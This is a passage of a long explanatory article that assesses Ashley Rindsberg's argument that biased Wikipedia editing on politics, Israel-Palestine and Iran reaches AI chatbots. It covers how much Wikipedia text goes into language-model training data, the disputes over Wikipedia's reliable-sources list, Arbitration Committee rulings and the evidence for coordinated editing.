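# Ashley Rindsberg's argument that Wikipedia editing bias reaches AI chatbots

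## How Wikipedia came to supply search engines and language models

Ashley Rindsberg is an American journalist who has written a series of articles since 2024 accusing Wikipedia of bias. The articles have appeared in Pirate Wires, an online publication where Rindsberg became a senior editor in October 2024, and in NeutralPOV, Rindsberg's newsletter about the encyclopedia's failings. In an earlier book, *The Gray Lady Winked* (2021), Rindsberg accused the New York Times of bending its reporting to suit its politics.

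Rindsberg's argument rests on four claims: small groups of editors slant Wikipedia articles on contested topics, the slanted text reaches AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini, it changes their answers, and the change is large enough to matter to readers. Slant here means a consistent tilt towards one side of a dispute in wording, choice of facts or choice of sources. Each claim needs its own evidence, because even a badly slanted article might never reach a chatbot, or might reach it and make no difference. The second claim, that Wikipedia text reaches AI systems, is the best documented of the four, at least up to 2023.

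### Who writes Wikipedia

Volunteers write Wikipedia, many of them under pseudonyms, and anyone can change most articles without a central editor's approval. Under the neutrality rule, an article should give each view weight in proportion to its standing in reliable published sources. Under the verifiability rule, readers must be able to check that a statement comes from such a source. Because neutrality is judged against sources, disputes about slant tend to become disputes about which sources are reliable. To help decide this, editors grade news outlets in a table known as the reliable sources list.

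Each article has a talk page where editors argue over its wording and try to reach consensus. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can lock a page or block an account. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers, ranks above them and settles serious conduct disputes on English Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that owns and runs the servers, does not usually write articles, and editors guard that division. Rindsberg's 2024 article *How the Regime Captured Wikipedia* recounts how 18 administrators and two more senior volunteers resigned in protest in 2019 after the Foundation bypassed the committee and banned an administrator called Fram for a year.

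### Two routes into an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of phrasing. An encyclopedia article remains in the model only through its effect on those numbers, although the model can sometimes reproduce a passage that recurred often in training.

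Some developers add mid-training, a shorter stage on a smaller selection of better text. Post-training follows, using examples and ratings of answers to shape how the model responds, including on political questions. It can weaken or strengthen a bias the model picked up in pretraining, or replace it with another.

With retrieval, the system instead looks up web pages when a user asks a question, and the model writes an answer from their text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, calls answers "closed-book" when they draw only on what the model learned in training and "open-book" when they also draw on documents. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% closed-book when given a few worked examples, against 68.0% for a smaller system that searched an index of 21 million documents. So a model can retain a great deal of factual material from training.

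Wikipedia text can reach an answer through training or through retrieval. An edit can affect a retrieved answer as soon as the search system picks up the new version, but edits take longer to reach answers through training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data. The report appeared in December 2025, but the Wikipedia file it describes stops at March 2023. Edits made in 2024 could not be in that file, though they could have entered the training data with the general web pages, which ran to the end of 2024.

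### From Google's panels to trillion-token collections

Search engines relied on Wikipedia before chatbots did, and in 2024 Rindsberg's argument was about search. Google ranked Wikipedia pages at or near the top for a vast number of queries and drew on them for its Knowledge Graph, the database behind the panels of facts beside search results. Rindsberg says that those panels appeared in one-third of all Google searches by 2016 and that Wikipedia served as Google's free, outsourced verification service. Google also helped fund Wikipedia, starting with $2 million in 2010. Readers could see much of this borrowing because a panel that quoted Wikipedia normally linked to the article.

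Language models made the borrowing harder to see, but for a few years their developers published the recipes. The GPT-3 paper lists five sources totalling 499 billion tokens. English Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of them:

3 billion ÷ 499 billion ≈ 0.6%

OpenAI did not sample the sources in proportion to their size. It gave Wikipedia a sampling weight of 3%, meaning that 3% of the text used in training came from there, five times its share of the collection. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so Wikipedia accounted for about 9 billion:

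3% × 300 billion = 9 billion, and 9 billion ÷ 3 billion = 3 passes

The paper gives a figure of 3.4 passes, and rounding in the published weights and token counts can explain the difference. Without the extra weight, training would have covered only about 60% of Wikipedia. The filtered web pages that made up most of the collection got 0.44 of a pass, so on average a Wikipedia article had nearly eight times the exposure of an ordinary web page. OpenAI said it added the weight for quality, and it accepted a small amount of overfitting (learning particular texts too closely) in exchange.

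Other developers did much the same. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) described an open collection of 22 datasets in which Wikipedia got three passes, and they valued it as clean expository prose on many subjects. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind set Wikipedia's weight at 2% for its Gopher model so that training would cover all of it once. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives a weight of 4.8% and 3.2 passes for Microsoft and Nvidia's model. For Meta's first LLaMA model, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported a weight of 4.5% for Wikipedia in 20 languages.

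These models are all old now. The Allen Institute's open models OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 are more recent. OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), had 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which included 3.7 billion from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. For Olmo 3, the figure was 2.51 billion out of 5.93 trillion.

| Model or collection | Wikipedia's share of collected text | Share of text used in pretraining | Passes | Source |
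|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| The Pile (2021) | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.0 | Gao and colleagues |
| LLaMA (2023) | 1.7% | 4.5% | 2.45 | Touvron and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | 0.09% | 0.09% | about 1 | *2 OLMo 2 Furious* |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 | *Olmo 3* |

(The collection shares for The Pile and LLaMA are by file size, the others by tokens.)

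Between GPT-3 and Olmo 3, Wikipedia's share of the collected text fell about fifteenfold, and its share of the text used in pretraining fell about seventyfold. Its share of the collected text fell mostly because the web pages grew to trillions of tokens while Wikipedia stayed at a few billion. Its share of the pretraining text also fell because of a decision to stop repeating Wikipedia. The amount of Wikipedia text used in pretraining dropped from roughly 10 billion tokens, counting repeats, to 2.5 billion.

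Olmo 3's developers later put back part of what they had taken out of pretraining. Their stated policy was that small, valuable sources are more useful in mid-training, and their mid-training text included 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that another model had generated from Wikipedia passages. That is 3% of the mid-training text, and more tokens than Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied in pretraining. This material was meant to improve reading comprehension, but it came from Wikipedia, and a count of encyclopedia pages would not include it.

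### Copies, paraphrases and filters

The direct share is also an undercount because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its text, and many sites do. *Wikipedia Text Reuse* (Alshomary, Völske and colleagues, 2018) searched a sample of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most training collections start, and found 1.6 million cases of reused Wikipedia text, using a method designed to catch reworded passages as well as exact copies. News stories, school notes and forum posts also pass on what their writers learned from a Wikipedia article without sharing a phrase with it, and no count of reused text can detect those.

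Web collections also contain Wikipedia itself. Its site is among the best represented in C4, a cleaned set of web pages that many developers have used, although *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that Google's patent site ranked first. *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes a model for finance, notes that C4 and The Pile already included old copies of Wikipedia. The developers added a fresh copy, which made up 3.35% of the model's training data. That figure excludes the Wikipedia text the model also received from C4 and The Pile.

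Developers filter out some of the Wikipedia text in their web data. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a web collection that blocked wikipedia.org, partly so that others could add a clean copy without duplication, though copies on other sites would have got past the block. Olmo 3's developers removed exact duplicates, near-duplicates and long repeated passages from their web pages, which cut the number of documents by 75%. Such steps remove most verbatim copies of an article but leave the paraphrases. Nobody has a good estimate of how much text those paraphrases contribute, so the true share for a modern model is higher than 0.04% by an unknown amount.

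Developers have also used Wikipedia to choose which other web pages go into training data. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of the filters developers use to select good web text, lists several that took Wikipedia as the model of quality, including GPT-3's. For LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited in Wikipedia from randomly chosen pages, then discarded those that did not resemble the cited ones. The remaining pages supplied 67% of the text used in training. The editors' choice of sources, which Rindsberg regards as slanted, could therefore in principle have affected far more text than the encyclopedia contains. But because the classifier sorted pages by resemblance, an outlet that editors refuse to cite could pass if its pages looked like ordinary news, and such a filter may do more to remove spam than to favour a party. The practice is also not universal.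 Olmo 3's developers used chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as their examples of good text.

### What the Foundation claims and what companies disclose

In 2023 Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wrote that every large language model trains on Wikipedia and that it is "almost always the largest source of training data". *Wikipedia's political bias*, a 2025 research review by Clayoquot and Bayer in the Signpost, a newspaper produced by Wikipedia's volunteers, found that the study she cited ranked Wikipedia second, with 0.19% of the tokens, behind a body of patents. Not every model trains on Wikipedia, either. The review describes two projects that left it out of training because of its licence. One of them, SILO, kept it in a separate store for the model to consult when answering.

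The same review also has contrary evidence from the Common Pile, a 2025 collection limited to public-domain and openly licensed text. The Foundation's wikis made up 8.6% of its training mix, the fifth-largest share, after receiving the highest available weight along with 18 other sources. Wikipedia's share therefore depends heavily on what other text a developer is willing to use. If a company today gave Wikipedia the weight it had in GPT-3's training, it would depart from the Allen Institute's practice, but no one outside the company would know.

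Major AI developers have stopped publishing their training recipes, so outsiders would not know how much of each source they use. Meta itemised LLaMA's sources in February 2023. Five months later, the summary of training data in *Llama 2* (2023) gave a total of 2 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish no table of sources and weights for the models behind their chatbots. When the Allen Institute tried to compare how much computation different models required for *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, it found that Mistral had not released even total token counts and that Alibaba's Qwen team had declined to give exact ones for its Qwen 2.5 models. The developers of one small open model complained in the *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) that reports on cutting-edge models often omit data sources and sampling weights.

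Researchers have tried to infer the makeup of training data from a model's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging the character sequences that occur most often in a sample of text, so the order of the merges gives clues to what the sample contained. Using this order, *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimated that 62.6% of the data for GPT-3.5 was computer code and that 39% of GPT-4o's was not in English. These estimates cover broad categories and don't show how much text came from a single website such as Wikipedia. For *An endangered species* (2025), Vetter, Jiang and McDowell interviewed experts on Wikipedia and language models. One of their key findings was that Wikipedia's role in training is unclear, and they called on large technology companies to be more open about it.

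Commercial deals are also only partial evidence of which companies use Wikipedia. In 2021 the Foundation launched Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that delivers Wikipedia data to companies in bulk, and in 2022 it named Google as the first paying customer. Wikimedia Enterprise announced a partnership with PleIAs, a French AI start-up, in February 2025, but according to Clayoquot and Bayer, it was keeping most of its paying customers confidential that June. Even a full customer list would not show every company that trains on Wikipedia, since anyone can download the text and train on it for free. Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, urged AI companies in June 2026 to "pay their fair share" because their millions of requests add to server costs.

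On October 29, 2026, the Foundation submitted a brief in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, asking the court to treat training on web pages differently from retrieving them to answer questions. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) traces the case to the companies' use of millions of Times articles in training. Under the brief's proposal, developers could still train on copied pages as fair use, the exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Chatbots that retrieve pages would have to follow the pages' licences, and Wikipedia's requires credit. If courts agreed, readers could trace a retrieved sentence to its article and editors, but they still couldn't trace what a model had learned in training. As of November 2, the judge had not decided whether to accept the brief, according to *Wikimedia asks judge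 to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026).

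## 2024: the case that small groups of editors slant Wikipedia

Rindsberg made the first of the four claims, that small groups of editors slant Wikipedia articles on contested topics, in three Pirate Wires pieces published between August and October 2024. The pieces differ considerably in how directly their evidence bears on the text of Wikipedia articles.

### The Foundation's politics

*How the Regime Captured Wikipedia*, the first of the three, is mostly about the Wikimedia Foundation. Rindsberg argues that the Foundation turned from hosting an encyclopedia to social activism, starting with the Movement Strategy, a long-term plan that its chief executive, Katherine Maher, launched in 2017. A central aim was "knowledge equity", which meant including people and viewpoints that Wikipedia had neglected. In 2016, the Foundation had created an endowment at the Tides Foundation, which funds progressive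 causes. The endowment held about $119 million by 2023. A separate equity fund gave $250,000 to a group that promotes an "intersectional scientific method".

Rindsberg suggests that some of this money came from Google, which gave Tides $59 million in 2016, $76 million in 2017 and $45 million in 2018. Those gifts add up to $180 million, well over the endowment's total assets, and Tides funds many other causes. Rindsberg does not show how much of Google's money, if any, reached Wikimedia.

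This evidence concerns an organisation that does not usually write articles. *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025), a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about the encyclopedia, adds that Wikipedia's sourcing standards long predate Maher. Rindsberg's most direct evidence about the articles themselves is a 2020 project in which editors set out to expand and promote pages on Black Lives Matter and police brutality. Writing more about one side's concerns can slant an encyclopedia, but Rindsberg quotes no slanted sentence from those pages.

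### The reliable sources list

On August 29, Rindsberg (2024) proposed in *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda* that if Wikipedia's reliable sources list favours left-leaning outlets, its articles will repeat those outlets' slant in a neutral-sounding voice.

The list marks outlets green for "generally reliable", yellow for "no consensus" and red for "generally unreliable". Rindsberg found the New York Times, CNN and NPR in green, along with Mother Jones and the socialist magazine Jacobin. The Federalist, the Washington Free Beacon and Fox News's coverage of politics were red, and editors had given the Daily Caller and Newsmax an even lower grade, "deprecated". The left-leaning New York tabloid the Daily News was green, while its right-leaning counterpart, the Post, was red. By Rindsberg's count, the Wall Street Journal and the defunct Weekly Standard were the only American conservative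 outlets in green.

Rindsberg's main example is a Wikipedia article listing presidential "czars", officials assigned to a particular issue. On July 24, 2024, three days after Joe Biden left the presidential race, the article listed Kamala Harris as border czar. An editor removed her the next afternoon. Axios, which Wikipedia rates as generally reliable, reported that Harris never had the title, but in 2021 it had written that Biden appointed her "as border czar". Harris was still missing from the list in late August, and Rindsberg concludes that Wikipedia's consensus often suits the Democratic Party and the press.

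The example shows that the sourcing rule settles little when a reliable outlet contradicts itself. It is weaker evidence of a partisan purge, for reasons that Rindsberg reports. Editors pointed out that someone had added Harris only the day before, so the removal restored the earlier version of the article. CNN had also reported in 2021 that Republicans were trying to attach the title to Harris and that the White House was objecting, so the dispute predated the campaign.

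Rindsberg also objects to the list's origin. A single editor started it in 2018, with the New York Times as its only green entry, and the community never formally adopted it. That editor then brought a case against Betty Wills, a colleague who had complained of bias against Donald Trump. Wills has since spoken under that name to Reason's *Can You Trust Wikipedia?* (2026). In one dispute, Wikipedia's article stated as fact that Trump frequently made false statements, and Wills wanted it to attribute that finding to media fact-checkers. The list's creator accused Wills of "repeatedly discrediting reliable sources", under a rule that the creator had written shortly before starting the list. An administrator banned Wills from articles on American politics nine minutes after Wills replied to the charges. The Arbitration Committee later overturned the ban, but the episode supports Rindsberg's point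 that editors could be punished for challenging a favoured source.

Who started the list matters less if it only records decisions editors had made elsewhere. The Wikipedian traces several grades to open discussions. Editors deprecated the Daily Mail in 2017, a year before the list existed, and the Daily Caller in 2019, for publishing false or fabricated stories. They had debated Breitbart at least 16 times. The blog also corrects Rindsberg's statement that Wikipedia prohibits deprecated sources, which editors discourage but do not ban. It names other outlets graded green that lean right or serve business readers, including Reason, The Economist and the Telegraph.

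Editors who defend the source grades argue that they reflect accuracy, not politics. Jimmy Wales told Reason that the right "tends to have a few more low-quality sources". Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales and is now one of its best-known critics, replied in the same piece that editors treat all intellectual virtue as belonging to one side. Sanger has called for abolishing source blacklists, as the 2025 reform proposal *Nine Theses on Wikipedia* terms them.

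Counting red and green outlets cannot show whether the grades are fair, because unfair grading and a real difference in quality would produce the same count. The Wikipedian's catalogue of false stories gives editors good reasons for particular red grades, but it covers only outlets that they marked down. Testing the grades properly would require checking similar outlets, such as the two New York tabloids, against one standard for errors and corrections. Even fair grades would not refute all of Rindsberg's argument. An outlet can get its facts right and still favor one side in its choice of subjects and words, and an encyclopedia that relied on such outlets would reflect those choices.

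The article's other examples all allege bias in the same direction. Eight days after Harris chose Tim Walz as her running mate, an editor deleted the entire criticism section from his page. Rindsberg also faults the pages on Hunter Biden's laptop and on a possible laboratory origin of COVID-19. Stephen Harrison, who covers Wikipedia for Slate, attacked this kind of selectivity on September 17, 2025, during a dispute over the article on Charlie Kirk, the murdered conservative activist. Rindsberg had complained in a Fox News op-ed that the article's first sentence called Kirk "right-wing", while articles on comparable left-wing figures carried no such label. In a passage reproduced by the writer Molly White, Harrison noted that volunteers had deleted edits suggesting Kirk "deserved it" within minutes or seconds, and that critics did not report this. He concluded that right-wing coverage is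 meant to undermine Wikipedia and that the people behind it have no real interest in how the site works.

Rindsberg's motives, whatever they are, don't make the examples false. How the examples were selected is a bigger problem, because a handful of pages chosen for leaning left can't show how the rest lean. Rindsberg's August article partly addresses this by citing a study by the researcher David Rozado, which compared the sentiment attached to left-wing and right-wing politicians across many articles.

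In both August articles, the slant reaches the public through Google. Rindsberg imagines voters who "googled the question" about Harris and notes that Wikipedia's page on Trump is the first result in a search for his name. Neither article mentions language models.

### Forty editors and 850,000 edits

The third article, Pirate Wires' *How Wikipedia's Pro-Hamas Editors Hijacked the Israel-Palestine Narrative*, appeared on October 24, 2024. Rindsberg alleges that around 40 editors ran a coordinated, years-long campaign to delegitimise Israel and present radical Islamist groups favourably. The article's opening summary does not mention AI. According to The Daily Wire's *Wikipedia Editors Colluded To Delegitimize Israel, Spread Radical Islamist Propaganda*, the article again describes Google as the channel through which Wikipedia's bias spreads.

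The Algemeiner's *Wikipedia's Quiet Revolution* reported Rindsberg's totals as about 850,000 edits to nearly 10,000 articles. Averages make them easier to judge:

850,000 ÷ 40 ≈ 21,000 edits per editor

850,000 ÷ 10,000 = 85 edits per article

So each editor made about two edits per article on average. 21,000 edits over ten years would come to about six a day. That is a lot for a volunteer, but Wikipedia's regulars commonly edit heavily. Fram, the administrator whose ban Rindsberg described in August, had made around 200,000 edits by 2019. A few people and a few disputed pages also usually account for much of such work, which the averages don't show.

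An edit is any saved change, from a comma to a new section, so the total number of edits doesn't show which side the changes helped or how many of them lasted. Two editors who each undo the other's work ten times add twenty edits to the count and may leave the article as it was. An edit that removes a claim favourable to Israel may be slanted or may correct an error, and a reader can tell which only by comparing the wording with the sources.

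Individual edits are therefore better evidence than the total. Rindsberg reports that six weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, one of the 40 editors took every reference to the group's 1988 charter out of Wikipedia's article on Hamas. In that charter, Hamas urged its followers to kill Jews and destroy Israel. The edit clearly favors Hamas, and most readers would expect the article to mention the charter. Rindsberg's total can't show how typical this edit was, but a sample of the 850,000 edits could, if the people judging them didn't know who had made them.

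Later accounts have exaggerated or conflated the figures. The Free Press' *Who Decides What's True on Wikipedia?* attributes over a million edits to the same 40 or so editors, and JNS's *When it comes to Israel and the Jews* credits Rindsberg with finding "millions". In March 2026, a Pirate Wires headline said that one banned editor had coordinated "over a million pro-hamas changes", which treats every edit in the count as propaganda.

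### Coordination and like-mindedness

Wikipedia's rules allow many people with the same opinion to edit the same articles, but they forbid canvassing, which means recruiting people to sway a discussion, and in particular arranging edits in private. The two can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, because editors who share a view and watch the same pages will turn up and vote together without any plan.

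Rindsberg's October article covers two groups, and the evidence of private coordination is much stronger for the smaller one, a channel on the Discord chat server of the activist group Tech for Palestine. Rindsberg describes it as "separate but complementary" to the 40 editors. Jewish Journal's *Gaming the Wiki System* (2025) published a 244-page dossier of screenshots from the channel, covering February to September 2024. Organisers kept a table of articles with an editor assigned to each. They also supplied a sentence about celebrities who had signed a letter calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, which members pasted into the celebrities' biographies.

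The server had 8,000 members, but one editor who had seen the whole channel told the newspaper that at least 12 editors knowingly broke the rules there. The newspaper put the number of affected articles at 114 or more, while Rindsberg's figure for the 40 editors was nearly 10,000. Other editors later removed many of the celebrity additions, but some remained in March 2025. Ynet's *Wikipedia has become a battlefield, and Israel is losing the fight* has since treated the two groups as one and credited Tech for Palestine with changing about 10,000 entries.

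Pro-Israel editors have organised in secret as well. A January 2024 motion on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard found that, since at least October 2023, one or more banned editors had been canvassing others to make edits for them "to promote a pro-Israel point of view".

### The Arbitration Committee's sanctions

The committee acted on the Discord channel first. According to Jewish Journal, on December 9, 2024 it banned one editor from Wikipedia, banned a second from articles on Israel and the Palestinians, and withdrew editing privileges from two more, one of whom had no evident link to the channel. The Jerusalem Post reported that five people were sanctioned. The committee relied on private evidence, and the editor it banned from Wikipedia denied canvassing. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reports that the committee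 banned two more editors from the site in April 2025 after reviewing the published dossier. These rulings confirm that pro-Palestinian activists organised edits in secret, but they concern the Discord group, not Rindsberg's 40.

Some of the 40 came before the committee in a broader case that closed on January 23, 2025, with eight editors banned indefinitely from the topic. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* describes six as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel. Bri's *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (2025) reports that the arbitrators also voted 8–6 against expelling one editor from Wikipedia altogether and imposed a suspended ban instead. That editor was on the pro-Israel side. The arbitrators also created a new penalty that limits an editor to making no more than a third of their edits in the topic area over any 30 days.

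Rindsberg presented the outcome as a vindication in Pirate Wires' *Wikipedia Supreme Court Enforces Sweeping Ban on Pro-Hamas Edit Gang* (2025). The article says that the six editors had coordinated edits to thousands of articles and that the committee opened its investigation after the October exposé. Its account of the bans omits the two pro-Israel editors. The Times of Israel reports that complaints against individual editors formally triggered the investigation, at a time when Pirate Wires and others were making accusations of bias.

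The ruling supports Rindsberg up to a point. All six editors were on the list of about 40, and one arbitrator wrote of a "pattern of editing that puts ideological interests above the project's interests". But the committee judges conduct, and it did not decide whether any article was slanted. The misconduct that The Times of Israel lists includes repeatedly undoing others' changes, closing debates unilaterally, insulting people and misrepresenting sources, which can affect an article's accuracy. The newspaper does not list secret coordination, Rindsberg's main charge against the 40. While the case was pending, The Signpost (2024) described an analysis of votes on renaming articles. The analysis found factions that divided by their view of the conflict, but like-minded editors acting separately could produce that pattern.

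### The Anti-Defamation League's numbers

In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tried to show coordination statistically. Its researchers picked out 30 editors by how little time passed between their edits on pages about Israel, Jews or Palestinians. They compared these with the 30 most active editors of the article on the Israel-Hamas war, the 30 most active on China-US relations, and 30 chosen at random from Wikipedia's 5,000 busiest editors. ADL reported these results:

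| Group of 30 editors | Messages mentioning another member, past 12 months | Edits within an hour of another member's on the same page, past 10 years | The same, past 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected of coordinating | 1,012 | 71,855 | 19,605 |
| Israel-Hamas war page | 234 | 45,925 | 16,063 |
| China-US relations page | 36 | 4,961 | 815 |
| Random busy editors | 6 | 486 | 42 |

The timing figures are weak evidence because ADL's researchers found closely timed edits in a group they had selected for closely timed edits. Opponents undoing each other's changes also edit minutes apart. Over the latest year, the figure for the war page's editors, whom ADL considers genuine, was within about 20% of the suspects' figure. ADL wrongly says in its commentary that the war page's editors had the higher figure for that period.

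The messages are somewhat better evidence, since they weren't used in the first step of the selection. But 1,012 in a year is fewer than three a day for the whole group, and the editors posted them on public talk pages, where Wikipedia wants editors to confer. The votes on keeping or deleting articles are stronger evidence. Members of the suspected group who voted on the same article agreed 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the war-page editors. This shows that the group voted as a bloc, but not that its members had a private arrangement. ADL is careful to say only that the group was "likely" working together off the site and "potentially" breaking the rules. The researchers also noticed unbroken stretches of six to eight hours of editing and wondered whether someone was paying for it, but had no evidence that anyone was.

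ADL attributes more than a million edits on over 10,000 articles to the 30 editors. That total has the same limits as Rindsberg's, but ADL also compares passages before and after editing, which shows the direction of the changes. On the Hamas page, the sentence saying that several governments call the group terrorist moved from the start of the second paragraph to near the end of the fourth. One editor deleted several peer-reviewed studies from the page on Palestinian political violence. Some changes also appear to have lasted. The introduction to the Zionism article came to say that Zionists wanted "as few Palestinian Arabs as possible" in a Jewish state, and in February 2025 an administrator barred further discussion of that wording for 12 months. ADL calls the earlier version neutral but does not compare either version with what historians have written, which is the test for neutrality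 under Wikipedia's own rules.

ADL was also in dispute with Wikipedia's editors, who had declared it unreliable on Israel and Zionism in June 2024. According to The Times of Israel, ADL said that several of the editors banned in January had taken part in that decision. The dispute is a reason to check the report's methods, which ADL described in enough detail for outsiders to criticise. The Signpost (2025) noted that a congressional committee cited the report in August 2025. ADL named ChatGPT and Google's Gemini among the systems that draw on Wikipedia, and urged the companies behind such tools to give less weight to Wikipedia's articles on Jews, Israel and the Middle East. It did not report testing whether a chatbot had repeated any of the edits.

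## 2025 and 2026: the argument is extended to chatbots

By January 2026, Rindsberg was linking Wikipedia's slant to chatbots, as the ADL had in March 2025. On January 20, NPOV, the outlet behind the NeutralPOV newsletter, published an investigation of Wikipedia's coverage of Iran. According to Iran International's *Pro-government editors wiped Iran rights abuses from Wikipedia* (2026), NPOV claimed that ChatGPT and similar systems often drew on compromised Wikipedia articles when users asked about Iranian leaders or events.

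This claim is harder to check than the one Rindsberg made about Google in 2024. Anyone could search for Donald Trump's name and see where Wikipedia's page ranked. A chatbot combines text from several places and rewords it, so a sentence that resembles Wikipedia's may come from a news report that Wikipedia's editors also used. Showing that an edit changed an answer requires comparing answers with and without the edit, for example by asking the same question shortly before and after it.

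In an interview with the podcaster Coleman Hughes, Rindsberg said that Wikipedia's article on the origin of COVID-19 favoured natural spillover from animals over a laboratory leak. Silent Lunch's *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs*, a newsletter post prompted by the interview, found that the article still dismissed a leak as speculation "not supported by evidence". The writer then asked three chatbots where the virus came from. Gemini answered that the evidence strongly favoured a natural origin and cited Wikipedia as its source. ChatGPT also leaned towards a natural origin. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was less certain and did not use Wikipedia for this answer.

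Gemini's citation shows that it could retrieve Wikipedia text, but not that this text determined its answer. Many scientific papers also favour a natural origin, and Gemini might have drawn its answer from those. Grok differs from Gemini and ChatGPT in its training as well as in the pages it looked up. Gemini and ChatGPT both made concessions when the author argued with them, which shows how easily a user can change a chatbot's answer, but not where its first answer came from.

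### Iran: deleted facts and state-media citations

NPOV's best evidence on Iran is a set of deletions. Editors had removed details of the 1988 mass executions, including the killing of women and children and the role of senior officials. They had also removed the life sentence that a Swedish court gave the Iranian official Hamid Nouri in 2022 for war crimes, and Albania's expulsion of two Iranian diplomats in 2018 over an alleged bomb plot. The sentence and the expulsion are on the public record, so deleting them is hard to defend unless they appeared elsewhere in Wikipedia.

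Much of this was known before anyone linked it to chatbots. NPOV cited a 2024 investigation by The Times as its source for the deletions of material about 1988. In October 2024, Pirate Wires alleged that the group of 40 editors appeared to promote the Iranian government's interests, partly by deleting "huge amounts of documented human rights crimes".

NPOV added an account of the editors' methods. In what it called "abrasive deletion", editors shortened a section through small cuts and then removed the rest as trivial. They also challenged the reliability of sources. On the page about the protests of 2017 and 2018, an editor called Mhhossein deleted paragraphs on conditions in Iran after the protests ended, citing a dispute over whether the dissident outlet Iran News Wire was reliable. NPOV attributed more than 11,000 edits on 2,228 pages to Mhhossein.

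The other editor it singled out, Iskandar323, was already facing expulsion. *Wikipedia Bans Leader of Pro-Hamas Edit Gang* (2026), a Pirate Wires article, reports that the Arbitration Committee had voted unanimously by January to ban the editor, and that the ban took effect in March after procedural challenges. The ban is good evidence that Iskandar323 broke Wikipedia's rules, but it is not evidence that Iran's government directed the edits. Iran International's account of the investigation offers no evidence that the government directed either editor.

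NPOV's findings on the protests of 2025 and 2026 were more favourable to Wikipedia. Its article on them had more than 400 sources, and no small group had written most of it. A new account called SwedishDutch disputed the casualty figures and the reliability of The Sunday Times and of Iran International itself, but the account was gone within hours.

Rindsberg brought the subject to a much larger audience in a 2026 Daily Mail article, which reported 29,000 examples of Wikipedia citing Iranian state media. The Jerusalem Post then made its own count, using Wikipedia's public interface to find every article that linked to any of 21 web domains it considered Iranian state media or affiliates of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It found 17,557 citations in English, about 60% of Rindsberg's figure, and 78,665 across the English, Persian, Arabic and Spanish editions. A different list of outlets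 could explain the gap between the two English figures.

The newspaper also offered two higher estimates: 157,330 if one includes deleted citations, and 275,327 if one includes indirect influence. These are almost exactly 2 and 3.5 times the verified total:

2 × 78,665 = 157,330, and 3.5 × 78,665 ≈ 275,327

The newspaper doesn't explain either multiplier, so only the verified count is useful.

Even that count shows little about slant. The English article with the most such citations, 156, was a list of military equipment made in Iran. The next three were about COVID-19 in Iran, the actor Shahab Hosseini and a season of Iran's football league. An Iranian news agency is an ordinary source for a football result, and the newspaper acknowledges that some of the citations are legitimate. It also found that suspicious edits clustered between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in Tehran, and suggested that people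 were editing in shifts. But those hours overlap with most of the European working day, and Iranians with no link to the government are also awake then.

Rindsberg's more serious charge is that editors were "copy-pasting text" from these outlets into articles. Testing that requires comparing the wording of the articles with that of the sources, because a count of links cannot show whether editors copied text.

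In this case, the claim that Wikipedia edits reach chatbots is an inference. AI Productivity's *Investigation Claims Iranian Propaganda Reaches ChatGPT Through Wikipedia Pipeline* summarises the Daily Mail article's reasoning, which is that the edits filter into language models because the models train on Wikipedia. The Jerusalem Post did not test any chatbot, and Iran International does not describe any comparison of chatbot answers before and after an edit.

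Deletions may also carry over to chatbots less well than additions. If an editor removes the mention of Nouri's sentence from Wikipedia, news reports of it and older copies of the article stay online. Training data drawn from general web pages would still include the sentence, though a chatbot that retrieves only the current Wikipedia page would miss it. Wikipedia is also only one of the sources that chatbots use on Iran. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of chatbot answers in Persian, found that governments, usually not Iran's, fund many of the sources the systems cite.

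### Al Jazeera: one account and 68% of an article

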